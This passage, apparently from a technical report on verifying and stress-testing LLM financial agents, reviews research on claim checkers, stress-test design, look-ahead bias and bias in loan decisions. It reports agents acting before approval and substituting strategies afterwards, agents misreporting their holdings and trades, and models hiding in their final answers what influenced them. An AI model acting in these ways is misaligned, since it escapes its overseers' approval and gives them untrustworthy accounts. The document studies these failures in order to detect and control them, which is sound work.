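*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) covers more of what an analyst writes. It splits an answer into individual claims of six types, including dates, comparisons and references to regulations. It recomputes ratios with 47 formula templates, but the verdict comes from a trained language model with 8 billion parameters, so the result is an estimate, not a proof.

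In tests, FinGround caught 90.2% of false claims, and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were false. It caught only 71.4% of false figures that were within 5% of the true one. If a company's revenue was $4.2 billion and the agent reported $4.3 billion, FinGround would have about a 29% chance of missing the error. A solver with the filed figure would detect this error as reliably as a larger one, provided the gap exceeded its tolerance.

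In FinGround's test data, 28.4% of the calculated figures were false. This does not necessarily contradict FinVerify's finding that arithmetic errors are rare, because a calculated figure can be false due to a wrong input, which Guan and colleagues would class as a source error. The answers in FinGround's data also came from older models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

### When the filing itself is wrong

As Guo and colleagues warn users, these verifiers check whether a claim agrees with a source, not whether the source is right. *AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) checks the filings themselves. In its example, a company reports total assets of 100, but its current assets of 60 and non-current assets of 45 add up to 105.

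AuditFlow combines fixed checking programs with three language-model agents that search for evidence. The test set contains 1,000 inconsistencies from 548 real filings by 319 companies, so filed data are not always a safe reference. Most of the accuracy came from the programs, which alone found both the reported and the expected value in 86.7% of cases. Adding the best-performing model raised this to 87.7%. In a smaller test, removing the programs lowered the same model's score from 88.7% to 62.0%, and another model's from 83.3% to 23.3%.

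Every test case contained a known violation, so the experiment could not measure how often AuditFlow raises false alarms about sound filings. Consistent figures can also be false. If a company invents sales and carries them through all its accounts, the totals will still agree.

### Right numbers attached to the wrong item

In one test, GPT-6 Astra had to find how many shares the investment group Point72 held in the games company Take-Two at the end of 2022. It answered 256, which appears in a filing but is the holding of just one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

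A number can match its source but be attributed to the wrong entity or period. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, call this a "right number, wrong account" error. Their benchmark has 540 questions about 2,163 filing documents and scores value and binding separately. The value check tests whether the digits and arithmetic match the source. The binding check tests whether the number refers to the right entity, concept, period, unit and scope.

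A quote check would pass the 256 because the filing contains that number. To catch the error, a verifier needs the rules for which affiliated firms count towards a group's holding, which the filing does not print beside the number. Units can cause similar errors, because investment managers gave values in these reports in thousands of dollars until the start of 2023 and in dollars after that. A correctly copied figure can therefore be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

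Zhu and colleagues tested agents based on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Depending on the agent, 95% to 99% of the scored figures passed the value check. Of the claims that failed a check, 68% to 82% had the right number attached to the wrong item. Questions about group holdings were the hardest. About 91% of the claims made in response passed the value check, but fewer than half passed the binding check.

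The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact rates. Only nine groups were usable for the group questions, and the error count includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without those cases, the range falls to 54–72%. Checking programs also need to be tested. When Zhu and colleagues fixed faults in their scorer, Claude's pass rate for binding rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although its answers had not changed. A financial analyst later reviewed a sample of failing claims and found this type of error in 86% of them.

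NumTrace measures these errors by comparing answers with references prepared in advance. A fund with a new question has no such reference, so its verifier would have to work out the correct binding from the filing and the reporting rules.

### Forecasts, valuations and recommendations

Suppose the example fund's agent expects the retailer to generate $1 of cash per share next year and assumes that this amount will grow by 4% a year indefinitely. If investors require a return of 9%, a standard formula values the share at

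$1 / (0.09 − 0.04) = $20.

A verifier can check the filed cash flow behind the forecast and repeat the division, but not confirm the 4% growth rate, because no filing records the retailer's future growth. The value is $25 at 5% growth and about $16.70 at 3%. A one-point change in the assumed rate is enough to turn a "sell" into a "buy".

A verifier can still test parts of a forecast. It can check whether the agent used only information available on the day of the forecast, and whether it quoted the company's own forecast correctly. But the company's forecast may also be wrong, so matching it does not make the agent's estimate true.

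Between 8.4% and 19.1% of claims in the research memos could not be directly fact-checked, even though Luo and colleagues had barred ratings, price targets and unsupported valuation assumptions. Claims about events after the reporting period also tended to be labelled "unverified" rather than "refuted", because nothing in the filings contradicted them. A memo can therefore contain no refuted claims even if its whole outlook is unsupported.

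A single answer can contain both facts and judgments. In a case from Guan and colleagues, an agent reported that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations were due after more than five years. It called this the majority and concluded that the schedule eased short-term pressure on Apple's cash. A program can establish that 43.3% is not a majority, but whether the payments due sooner put pressure on Apple's cash is a judgment that depends on the company's other commitments and on what counts as pressure.

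Waiting for the outcome only partly helps to verify a figure. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, notes that results often arrive after a meaningful delay, by which time the fund has already had to decide. A single result is also weak evidence. If an agent gives a share a 70% chance of rising and the share falls, the forecast may still have been sound, since that should happen three times in ten. With many past forecasts, the fund can estimate how reliable its agent has been, but it cannot verify today's forecast.

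### Stated reasons and actual causes

An agent may justify a purchase by stating that the retailer's cash flow rose by 12%. A verifier can confirm the 12%, but an enthusiastic headline in the prompt might have led the agent to propose the same purchase even if cash flow had fallen. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

Researchers can test this by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that favours one answer, and checking whether the model acknowledges it. With reasoning models, they can check both the intermediate text and the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports acknowledgements of the hint in 87.5% of intermediate texts but only 28.6% of final answers. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its intermediate texts and none of its answers. A bank that keeps only the final credit memo could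 therefore lose the evidence of what influenced the memo.

These figures are approximate because they come from keyword searches. *Lie to Me* also scored faithfulness with two automated methods, which gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. Intermediate texts are also an incomplete record. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which reasoning models revealed some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

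*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation helps other models predict its answer to a changed version of the question. However, about 7% of the explanations from the most advanced models, and about 15% from small ones, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether four men or four women would die. It explained its choice by a principle of not intervening, but it did intervene when the researchers swapped the sexes.

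Asking for an explanation may also change the decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. If the fund asks for reasons only during an audit, it may be examining a different decision process from the one that placed the orders.

For lenders, a false explanation can be a legal problem. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) notes that under US Regulation B, a notice refusing credit must give the principal reasons. Suppose an LLM refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode but gives high debt as the reason. Even if the debt figure is correct, the notice gives the wrong reason for the refusal.

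If a model gives high debt as its reason for refusing a loan, the lender can lower the debt figure in the application and run the model again. If the model now approves the loan, debt did affect the decision. If it still refuses, the stated reason may be false, or it may be true but a second reason, such as a short credit history, is also enough for a refusal. The lender would have to change both together to find this out, and an application has many possible combinations of reasons.

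Lenders can avoid much of this problem by having the LLM extract the figures and fixed rules make the decision. The rules then determine the reasons for a refusal, and a program can check the notice against those reasons. This works only for loans that the lender is willing to decide by rules, and the lender loses the discretion that may have been the reason for using an LLM.

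## How is an LLM decision system stress-tested, and what does a pass show?

A scenario stress test can show how the example fund's agent would behave if share prices fell by a fifth in one morning, provided the fund's staff design it to test the agent's decisions as well as the portfolio. Checking an order against the rules, or a figure against a filing, does not show this.

An ordinary stress test applies a shock to fixed holdings and computes the loss. Suppose a fund has $50 million in cash and $5 million in each of ten companies, four retailers and six banks. If all share prices fall by 20%, the loss is 0.20 × $50 million = $10 million, or 10% of the fund. Anyone with the list of holdings will compute the same loss.

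An agent may change the holdings during the shock, so the loss also depends on its orders and on how prices move next. The table compares three responses to the same 20% fall. The first agent does nothing, the second sells all ten holdings for $4 million each, and the third buys another $2 million of each company. The gate would pass all of these orders if the trade limit applies to each order separately. The figures exclude fees and any effect of the orders on prices.

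| Response to the 20% fall | Loss if prices end the day 10% below the start | Loss if prices end the day 30% below the start |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | $5 million | $15 million |
| Sell everything | $10 million | $10 million |
| Buy $20 million more | $2.5 million | $17.5 million |

"A 20% fall" is therefore an incomplete scenario for an agent. Staff also have to specify how prices move afterwards, what is in the news and which tools still work. The loss is also a poor measure of the agent's behaviour, because selling everything is the worst of the three responses in one column and the best in the other.

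### A protocol for testing the agent

The same prompt can lead to different orders, so one simulated crash settles little. A usable protocol has five parts:

1. Every run begins from the same saved state, which includes the holdings, cash, instructions, model version, tools and documents.
2. Each shocked run has a normal partner that differs only in the shock.
3. The staff repeat each pair many times.
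4. They write down what counts as a failure before they see any results.
5. They log every prompt, tool result, proposed order and refusal by the gate.

Suppose the staff define a failure as selling more than $15 million of shares in a day, and run 200 pairs of tests, each with one shocked run and one normal run. The agent fails in 18 of the shocked runs and 4 of the normal ones. Without the normal runs, the staff would blame the shock for all 18 failures. The failure rate is 7 percentage points higher in the shocked runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.6 to 11.4 points if the runs are independent. A single pair would probably have shown no failure. If the managers find the result unacceptable, they can have the gate enforce a daily cap on sales.

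KTD-FIN, a benchmark for trading agents, has several of these features, although it measures trading skill, not behaviour in a crisis. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had ten models trade the shares in a Chinese index in a simulator, with identical prompts, tools and rules and several runs per model. The simulator logs invalid orders instead of silently correcting them, and it places no trade if a model still hasn't produced a valid order after three retries. A stress tester would need this log, because an agent that holds its shares through a crash may have judged the fall to be temporary or may have failed to write a valid order.

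Even long tests need to be repeated. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a single run over a year of trading was not enough to distinguish most of the models from one another.

### Four kinds of shock

A market shock is a real change in prices, interest rates or trading volume. Competent managers may disagree about the right response, so the failure criteria have to be limits on behaviour, such as a cap on daily sales.

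An agent's response to false information is easier to judge. If the staff plant a false report that a retailer has invented its sales, the simulated company stays the same, so the normal run shows what the agent does with correct information. They might fail an agent that sells at once on a single unconfirmed report and pass one that looks for a second source. To test missing information, they could delete the morning's prices and see whether the agent stops trading or keeps trading on yesterday's.

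Testing with faulty tools also checks the software around the model. Suppose the broker accepts an order for $4 million, but the confirmation never arrives. An agent that resubmits the order will buy $8 million unless the gate counts outstanding orders. Knight Capital's router failed in a similar way in 2012.

Staff also stress-test a change of model version, although it is not a market event. They run every scenario on the old and new versions and compare the failures one by one. Equal failure rates are not enough, because the new version may fail in scenarios that the old one handled well.

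### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the staff draw 300 scenarios at random from a large collection, run each one once, and record no failures. Let *p* be the probability that the agent fails a scenario drawn in this way. As with the 1,000 clean orders earlier, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of *n* independent clean runs drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

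For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If 300 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If each run contains one decision, a 1% rate would mean about 100 failures in 10,000 decisions under the same conditions. A broker whose 10,000 customers all use the agent could see that many failures in one morning. The true failure rate could also be zero. The test shows only that a rate above 1% would have produced no failures in 300 runs less than 5% of the time.

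To lower the bound to one failure in 10,000, the staff would need 30,000 runs without a failure. Finding that many scenarios that differ in ways that matter would be harder than running them. Zhu and colleagues report that one model takes 6 to 12 hours to trade through 548 days three times. At that speed, 30,000 one-day runs would take five to nine days, or less if the staff used several connections at once.

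Repeating a few scenarios many times is no substitute for testing many different ones. Suppose the staff write ten scenarios and run each 30 times. If the agent always passes or always fails a given scenario, the repeats add nothing, so the effective sample is ten and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%. Most agents probably fall between this extreme and full independence between runs, so the staff should report the number of scenarios as well as the number of runs.

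The bound also assumes that the staff test only once. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 runs. If the staff respond to each failed test with a small change that doesn't affect the failure rate, and then test again, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The staff can avoid this by logging every attempt and keeping a set of scenarios that nobody uses until the final test.

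Even a properly obtained bound applies only to the distribution of scenarios that the staff sampled. If every scenario contains a fall of between 10% and 30%, the bound does not cover failures in a 45% fall or on a day when the exchange closes early. A real crisis is not drawn from the staff's scenarios, and more runs cannot show how closely the next crisis will resemble them.

The bound no longer holds once the system changes, because *p* depends on the model, the prompt and the data. If an engineer adds "protect investors' capital" to the instructions, the agent may sell sooner when prices fall, and the 300 old runs do not bound the new failure rate. The same is true after a switch to a new model version or news supplier. After a minor change, the old results may still be a reason to expect similar behaviour, but they do not provide a statistical bound.

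### Why past crises are poor tests

Past crises are indisputably plausible test scenarios, but an LLM may have read how they ended. Suppose the staff replay 16 March 2020, during the pandemic crash. US shares reached their lowest point a week later, and many articles in the training data mention this. An agent that holds its shares in the replay may be recalling the recovery, which it couldn't do in a new crisis.

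Look-ahead bias occurs when a test benefits from information that nobody had at the time. Researchers prevent this in an ordinary backtest, a trial on past data, by withholding later figures, but an LLM may already have learned those figures in training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites an experiment by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, who asked a model for past values of economic and financial variables. The model often reproduced values from before its training cutoff almost exactly.

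Memory can inflate trading results too. *Profit Mirage* (2025) re-tested published trading agents on data from after their models' release. Even the best agent's performance dropped by 50%, and almost none of the agents beat a random baseline. A more difficult market could explain part of the drop, but *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites separate work, FINSABER, in which much of the apparent excess return from LLMs disappeared after researchers controlled for look-ahead bias and the omission of failed companies.

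Telling a model to ignore later events does not reliably stop it from using them. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) of the Bank of Russia tested whether models obey. In one prompt, they give the date as 15 May 2005, supply current US growth, inflation and interest rates, forbid any knowledge of the world after May 2002, and ask for a forecast of the interest rate a year later. In the paper's example, Kimi-K2 cited only what it remembered from before 2002 and forecast 5%, which was the actual rate.

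One correct forecast of 5% doesn't show that a model ignored the 2002 cutoff, since sound reasoning could lead to the same number. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore run the prompt many times, then change its current date to one far beyond the model's release, keeping the cutoff and the statistics unchanged. A model that followed the cutoff should produce the same distribution of forecasts for both dates, but none of the models they tested did.

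Their second test moves the cutoff itself to detect a subtler problem they call context bias. A model's training data contains far more about 2005 than the prompt does, such as speeches and policy debates, but lacks this background for any period after training. The model's past accuracy can therefore overstate its future accuracy even if it never recalls an outcome. All the models failed this test too. The results are preliminary and concern economic forecasts, not trades. A model might also forecast differently simply because a date is in the distant future. Still, a fund that relies on such an instruction should run the first test on its own prompt, because the test requires little more than changing a date.

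Memory can also make a model do worse. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that confidently wrong recall harmed forecasts more than having no recall. An agent that misremembers 2008 may fail a replay that it would have passed with no memory of the period, so a historical test can wrongly fail an agent as well as wrongly pass one.

### Hiding, altering or inventing the past

The cleanest remedy is to test only on events that happened after the model was trained. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this for economic indicators by collecting forecasts before the official figures come out. This is harder for stress tests, because testers have to wait for a crash to happen. Each new model also leaves a shorter period of unseen events to test on.

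Another remedy is to hide company names and dates. KTD-FIN replaces both with placeholder codes, in the prompt and in everything the tools return, but computes returns and volatility from the real prices. In a preliminary check, a model that could see the real stock codes recommended buying more of a "defensive blue-chip", although its data contained only figures derived from prices and trading volumes. Given the same figures without the stock codes, it declined to trade in all 25 trials.

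Zhu and colleagues tested whether ten models could identify the share and the date from masked data, using 200 samples. The best model included the right share among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model identified both the share, within five guesses, and the date, within seven trading days, in more than 1.5% of cases.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, however, found that masking did not prevent recall. The results may differ because KTD-FIN contains no news or company reports. A retailer's report with the name removed still describes its shops, products and rivals, and a 34% fall in the US market within five weeks points to early 2020 even without a date. The example fund's agent reads news, so its staff would have to run their own guessing test before they trusted a masked replay. Masking also changes the system under test. Zhu and colleagues found that it shifted the reasons a model gave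 from brands to numerical rankings, whereas the fund's live agent will see the brands.

The staff can also test the system on altered historical data. *Profit Mirage* changes key market inputs, which exposes agents that act on remembered outcomes instead of the data supplied. The fund could, for example, replay March 2020 with prices that keep falling until June. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) anonymizes company names and, as a control, randomly shuffles the model's signals. If the shuffled signals predicted returns as well as the originals, the originals would contain no real information.

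*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) presents FINCAD, a method meant to suppress a model's memory of a company and date as it generates text. It uses a second prompt designed to bring out that memory, then reduces the memory's influence on each new token. The method was tested on five models and five very large companies. For the most affected model, it cut average returns in the memorised period by 67.1%. In 2025, outside that period, the three larger models' results barely changed, as expected if FINCAD removes memory and leaves skill intact. But FINCAD changes how the model generates text, so a fund would be stress-testing a modified version of its agent. It also needs token probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide.

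With synthetic data, the staff invent the companies, accounts, news and crash, so the model has no real outcome to recall. It may still recognise the type of exercise. In the simulated markets of *Machine Spirits* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the equation that set the market price, although its prompt did not contain it. Most of the leading models in that study showed some sign of prior knowledge, but the researchers concluded that it did not drive the models' main behaviour.

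### Should a language model write the scenarios?

An ordinary stress test on fixed holdings needs only a few percentages, while a synthetic test for an agent also needs headlines, company statements and price histories that are consistent with each other. An LLM can write these quickly, but it may be a poor judge of how severe the crisis should be.

The revised version of *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025) uses two models, GPT-5.6-luna and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, to write severe but coherent economic scenarios for the G7 countries in the last quarter of 2027. Each scenario includes figures for growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate. Soleimani ran 30 prompt templates, such as a financial crisis spreading from emerging markets, for each country with both models, with and without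 related country profiles and recent news. This makes 7 × 30 × 2 × 2 = 840 scenarios per run.

Software subtracted International Monetary Fund forecasts, or current interest rates, from each scenario's figures and converted the differences into losses on two portfolios. It measured these losses as value at risk, here the loss that a portfolio exceeds in only 5% of quarters. For a portfolio of 60% US shares, 30% government bonds and 10% gold, the historical value at risk was 4.9%. GPT's scenarios raised it to an average of 3.94 times that, or about 19%.

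An automatic filter rejected implausible values, such as inflation above 20% or growth beyond 10% in either direction, and certain contradictory combinations. It also scored how well each scenario's explanation and figures fitted together. It removed only 2 of GPT's 840 scenarios and 96 of Llama's. Soleimani calls the filter a guardrail and does not claim that an economist would find the remaining scenarios realistic. A simpler check compared the level each model gave for a variable with the change from the baseline it stated. In 89.5% of Llama's accepted scenarios, the two were inconsistent by more than half a percentage point for at least one variable, while GPT's figures were always consistent.

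The choice of template accounted for 87% of the variance in GPT's risk figures that other factors in the analysis did not explain. The ten most severe scenarios all came from the emerging-markets template. These results reflect the study's design more than the model, because the templates prescribed ranges for how far growth should fall. When Soleimani removed those ranges, GPT's average shortfall in growth shrank from 3.85 to 2.20 percentage points, its scenarios became much more alike, and value at risk fell by 17%.

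The loss figures depend on another human choice. Soleimani assumed that each percentage point of lost growth lowers share prices by 3.5%. This gave an average multiple of 4.06 across both portfolios, while assumptions of 2% and 5% gave 3.48 and 4.61. An attempt to estimate the relationship from 43 quarters of US data gave an unusable result with the wrong sign.

Reading the scenarios would not have revealed these problems. For the more severe scenarios, the tone of the explanation had almost no relation to the size of the fall in growth, at least when an automatic classifier scored the tone. A risk committee may therefore approve a scenario that sounds alarming but contains only a mild fall in growth. A second run with identical settings gave nearly the same average risk but reproduced only 54% of the growth figures, so a fund that wants to repeat a test has to save the scenarios.

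An agent may share its scenario writer's weaknesses if both are built on the same model. If that model tends to generate shallow recessions, the tests may be mild and the agent may be unprepared for anything worse. This remains a hypothesis, because Soleimani did not test any agents and the result without prescribed ranges comes from one run of one model. Similarly, when translating loan covenants, two models with the same early training sometimes produced the same wrong formula. Soleimani adds that if many institutions use similar prompts, their scenarios may be more alike than their varied stories suggest.

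The fund's staff should therefore set the severity themselves and have a model write the documents around it, as Soleimani also recommends. A model from another developer would probably reduce shared blind spots, and people should write some scenarios unaided.

### Starting from the failure

In the tests described so far, someone chooses a shock and observes the result. A reverse stress test starts with the bad result and works back to market conditions that could plausibly produce it, as *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) explains. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) describes the usual quantitative method, which fixes a critical loss and then searches for the most likely conditions that would cause it.

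For fixed holdings this can be a short calculation. Suppose the managers want to know what would cost the fund $15 million. Let *a* be the fall in the retailers' shares, worth $20 million in total, and *b* the fall in the banks', worth $30 million. The condition is

20*a* + 30*b* = 15.

Many combinations satisfy this, including a 30% fall in both and a 50% fall in the banks alone. If the two falls are independent and follow normal distributions centred on zero with equal spread, the most likely combination is the one with the smallest *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup>, which is a fall of about 23% in the retailers and 35% in the banks. In a real crisis most shares fall together, so a serious calculation would include their correlation, which would move the answer towards equal falls.

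No such equation describes an agent, so the staff have to search for failures by simulation. They might define failure as selling more than $30 million of shares in a day, then vary the size of the fall, the tone of the news, the delay in the price feed and the time of day. Five sizes, three tones, two delays and two times make 60 combinations, and 20 runs of each make 1,200 runs in total. They then rerun the worst combinations with one element removed each time. If the agent sells out after a 15% fall with an empty news feed, but not after the same fall with normal news, the missing news is part of the cause.

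Because the staff deliberately look for trouble in such a search, the share of failures does not estimate the agent's failure rate, and the rule of three does not apply if they find none. A search that finds a failure is more informative because it gives the managers something to fix. They could have the gate require human approval for large sales whenever the news feed is empty. That would change the system, so the count of clean runs would restart from zero.

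## What have stress tests of single financial agents found?

Most published stress tests of financial agents change one thing at a time and compare the result with a normal run, as the protocol above requires. Few researchers have repeated their runs often enough to estimate a failure rate. But some have published enough detail to trace how a wrong input led to a loss.

### From a false holding to a 61% loss

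*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gave simulated trading agents $5,000 each and replayed share prices from October 2025 for about 100 companies in the Nasdaq-100 index. It tested adaptive agents, which choose their own tools and steps, and procedural agents, which follow a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. Each disturbed run had one corrupted component but otherwise matched the normal run. The table gives the return over the month.

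| What was false | Adaptive agent, normal / disturbed | Procedural agent, normal / disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| News | 11.59% / 5.26% | not reported / 5.83% |
| Instructions (key preferences reversed) | 7.81% / 0.89% | 0.91% / 0.57% |
| Record of past trades | 7.81% / 1.88% | 0.99% / −0.17% |
| Current holdings | 7.81% / 9.83% | 0.91% / −61.02% |

The 61% loss began when the software misreported the procedural agent's holdings. Whenever the agent looked them up, the software reported the same positive number of certain shares, regardless of how many the agent owned. The agent sold some to rebalance its portfolio, looked again, saw the same number and sold more. Once it had sold all the shares it owned, every further sale was a short sale, which means selling borrowed shares and having to buy them back later. Short sellers lose money when prices rise, and prices rose that month, leaving the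 agent with $1,928.82. Its average exposure was about 6.5 times the value of its account, so a 1% rise in the shares it had sold short could cost it about 6.5% of its money.

The example fund's gate would have stopped this at the first short sale if it took its figures from the broker and allowed only sales of shares the fund owns. A gate that read the same false figure as the agent would have kept approving the sales. The experiment also had the correct figures, in a separate log that the agent did not see.

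The adaptive agent received the opposite error. The software always reported that the agent owned none of a particular share, so the agent kept buying it. The agent's return rose because the market was rising, so its profit did not reveal the fault, but its largest holding grew from 39% to 63% of the portfolio. The reversed instructions had a more visible effect on this agent, which made 391 trades instead of 47 and at one point had almost everything in a single share.

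In another test, the adaptive agent received false prices for three days. On the first day, Microsoft and Apple appeared to have fallen by about 60%, and the agent spent most of its cash on their shares. The next day the prices appeared to recover, and it sold everything. On the third day it listed nine Apple shares that it no longer owned and decided to hold them. Yan and colleagues call this a hallucination. However, according to their published log, that day's input indicated that part of the holding remained, so the agent may have relied on that input.

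The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence because Yan and colleagues do not name the language model or report repeated runs. A fall from 0.91% to 0.57% could easily be chance. The procedural agent's 5.83% return with false news is far above its normal returns in the other tests, so the news test probably used different conditions for that agent. The collapse to $1,928.82 is stronger evidence, because the mechanism is visible and the loss is far larger than the gaps between normal runs. The reported experiments do not disturb the framework's fourth component, the tools that carry out trades.

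### Controls in strategy development

An agent can also go wrong before any trading starts, while it turns a written idea into a program that trades. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, built QuantHarness, software that controls this process from outside the model, GPT-5.5. QuantHarness selects the information for each stage, limits which tools the agent can use, and checks that the strategy someone approved is the one that goes forward.

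The stress tests consisted of 30 strategy-writing tasks, each with an opportunity created for a specific fault. Every task was run with and without the relevant control.

| Opportunity for a fault | Faults with the control | Faults without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected and outdated decisions mixed in with the current ones | 0 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| A chance to avoid a delay by creating data files before approval | 0 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
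| A different strategy substituted after approval | 0 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

Mao and colleagues report the last result as 0 of 30 versus 14 of 30, but they substituted a strategy in only 14 of the 30 cases.

The information filter clearly made a difference. If it had no effect, a result in which all 11 differences between the paired runs favoured the filter would occur only about once in 1,000 experiments. That does not show that the filter never fails. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the highest failure rate still compatible with 30 clean runs at the 95% level is

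(1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> ≈ 0.095.

The true rate could therefore be about 9.5%, or nearly one task in ten. For the 14 substituted strategies the limit is 19%.

The other two controls check whether a tool call is allowed at a given stage and whether two files are identical. Engineers could prove that code correct, as with the example fund's gate, so sampling is a poor way to assess it. The information filter needs the larger sample because a person or program has to work out which earlier decisions still apply.

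When nobody planted a fault, the filter mattered much less. The first version of the strategy was correct in 25 of 30 tasks with the filter and 23 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The tool control had a clearer effect, with all 30 tasks completed correctly, compared with 23 without it.

Mao and colleagues also compared QuantHarness with four general coding agents on 97 tasks, with all five systems using GPT-5.5. QuantHarness completed 90.7% of the tasks correctly, and the others completed between 74.2% and 84.5%. Aider, one of the general agents, produced strategies that ran without error in 94.9% of tasks but met every requirement, with evidence, in only 79.4%. A fund that checked only whether strategies ran would also have accepted those that did not meet this stricter standard.

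### Does an agent learn from the orders it is refused?

Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, used a simulator called TradeArena to test whether a gate that explains its refusals helps the agent propose better orders. Five models each made 52 weekly decisions about a US share index, Bitcoin and Ethereum, and a gate cut back positions that were too large. Each model traded under three conditions: with true reports of what the gate had done, with made-up reports in the same format, and with no reports.

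The gap in the table measures how much the gate still had to cut late in the run. A gap of 0.46 means the cuts added up to 46% of the portfolio's value.

| Model | Return with true / made-up / no reports | Gap with true / made-up / no reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −23.2% / −30.6% / −31.2% | 0.46 / 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8% / −20.9% / −24.6% | 0.24 / 0.44 / 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −12.5% / −27.4% / −30.6% | 0.60 / 0.57 / 0.57 |
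| GLM-5 | −30.6% / −30.5% / −29.4% | 0.55 / 0.55 / 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −16.9% / −27.4% / −26.6% | 0.50 / 0.59 / 0.62 |

Compared with no reports, true reports reduced the gap for four of the five models and improved returns for three. Gemini moved closest to the limits but lost more money than it did without reports. Each condition was run only once, so small differences in the table mean little. The finding that models still needed the gate despite feedback is more robust. The gate had to intervene again at the next decision after 61% to 85% of interventions, depending on the model.

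Xue also had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro trade 51 US stocks for 40 hours of market time. At one point GPT-5.5 proposed putting the equivalent of 160% of the portfolio into Alphabet's two classes of shares, whose prices move almost identically. The gate cut this to 9.5%. In its written reasons, the model usually discussed each class's recent rise separately and rarely mentioned that the two would fall together.

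GPT-5.5 made the same proposal for the oil companies ExxonMobil and Chevron. The example fund's 10% limit would reduce each to 10%, but the fund could still end up with 20% in two companies whose shares tend to fall on the same day. To prevent that, the managers would have to decide which shares are related and limit the fund's total holding in each group.

### Faults on ordinary days

*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models without introducing any shocks. The models traded ten Chinese technology shares in a simulated account from March to June 2026, using real prices, news and company announcements. Each model made three decisions a day, and together they made 3,198. The researchers then compared the models' reports with their orders, accounts and sources.

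An audit of 1,070 decision points at which a model traded found at least one gap at 73% of them. A gap is either a confirmed fault or a question that the records could not settle. The most common type was poor use of evidence, found at 67% of the points (63% counting only confirmed faults). A typical example would be a model citing a company's growing revenue to justify a purchase while ignoring the large losses in the same document. Other gaps concerned the trading account. Claude Haiku 4.5's statements about its positions, costs or cash failed the check at 49% of its trading points, and Qwen3 235B's descriptions of its trades did not match the account at 25% of its trading points.

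Claude Opus 4.5 earned the highest return, 10.84%, but had gaps at 68% of its trading points. This supports the case for auditing decisions as well as profits, although an omitted fact does not make a trade bad. The audit also involves judgment. Two of the researchers labelled the evidence, and outside practitioners helped them settle disagreements.

Liu and colleagues also recalculated the returns without the flagged trades. Removing those with evidence gaps raised the average return by 8.9 percentage points, but removing the same number of purchases and sales at random raised it by about 5.3 points. Most of the gain therefore came from trading less. The rest is within the range that random removal can produce, so it does not prove that the audit finds bad trades.

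### Changing an irrelevant detail in a loan application

Testers can isolate the cause of a credit decision more easily than the cause of a trade. They change one detail of an application, keep the applicant's finances the same and run the model again.

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to rate a $10,000 loan request on a scale of 0 to 100. The applicant always earned $50,000 and had $5,000 in savings and a credit score of 680. The 32 applicant profiles varied in gender, race, age, citizenship and education, and each model rated each profile ten times. White men without a degree received the lowest average rating, 75.9, and Black women with a degree received the highest, 78.8, a gap of 2.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 4.0).

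About half of the gap comes from education, which a lender might consider relevant to future income. Race and gender account for the rest. The effect is small on a 100-point scale, but a lender that approved every rating of 77 or more would tend to approve one group and reject the other, although their finances are identical. The prompt stated the applicant's race, which a real application may not do.

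*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications, in pairs that differed in one respect. The models approved or rejected each application, and the researchers looked for influences on these decisions that were usually missing from the models' written reasoning. The effects they found changed approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Five models favoured women. Two versions of Gemma 3 favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

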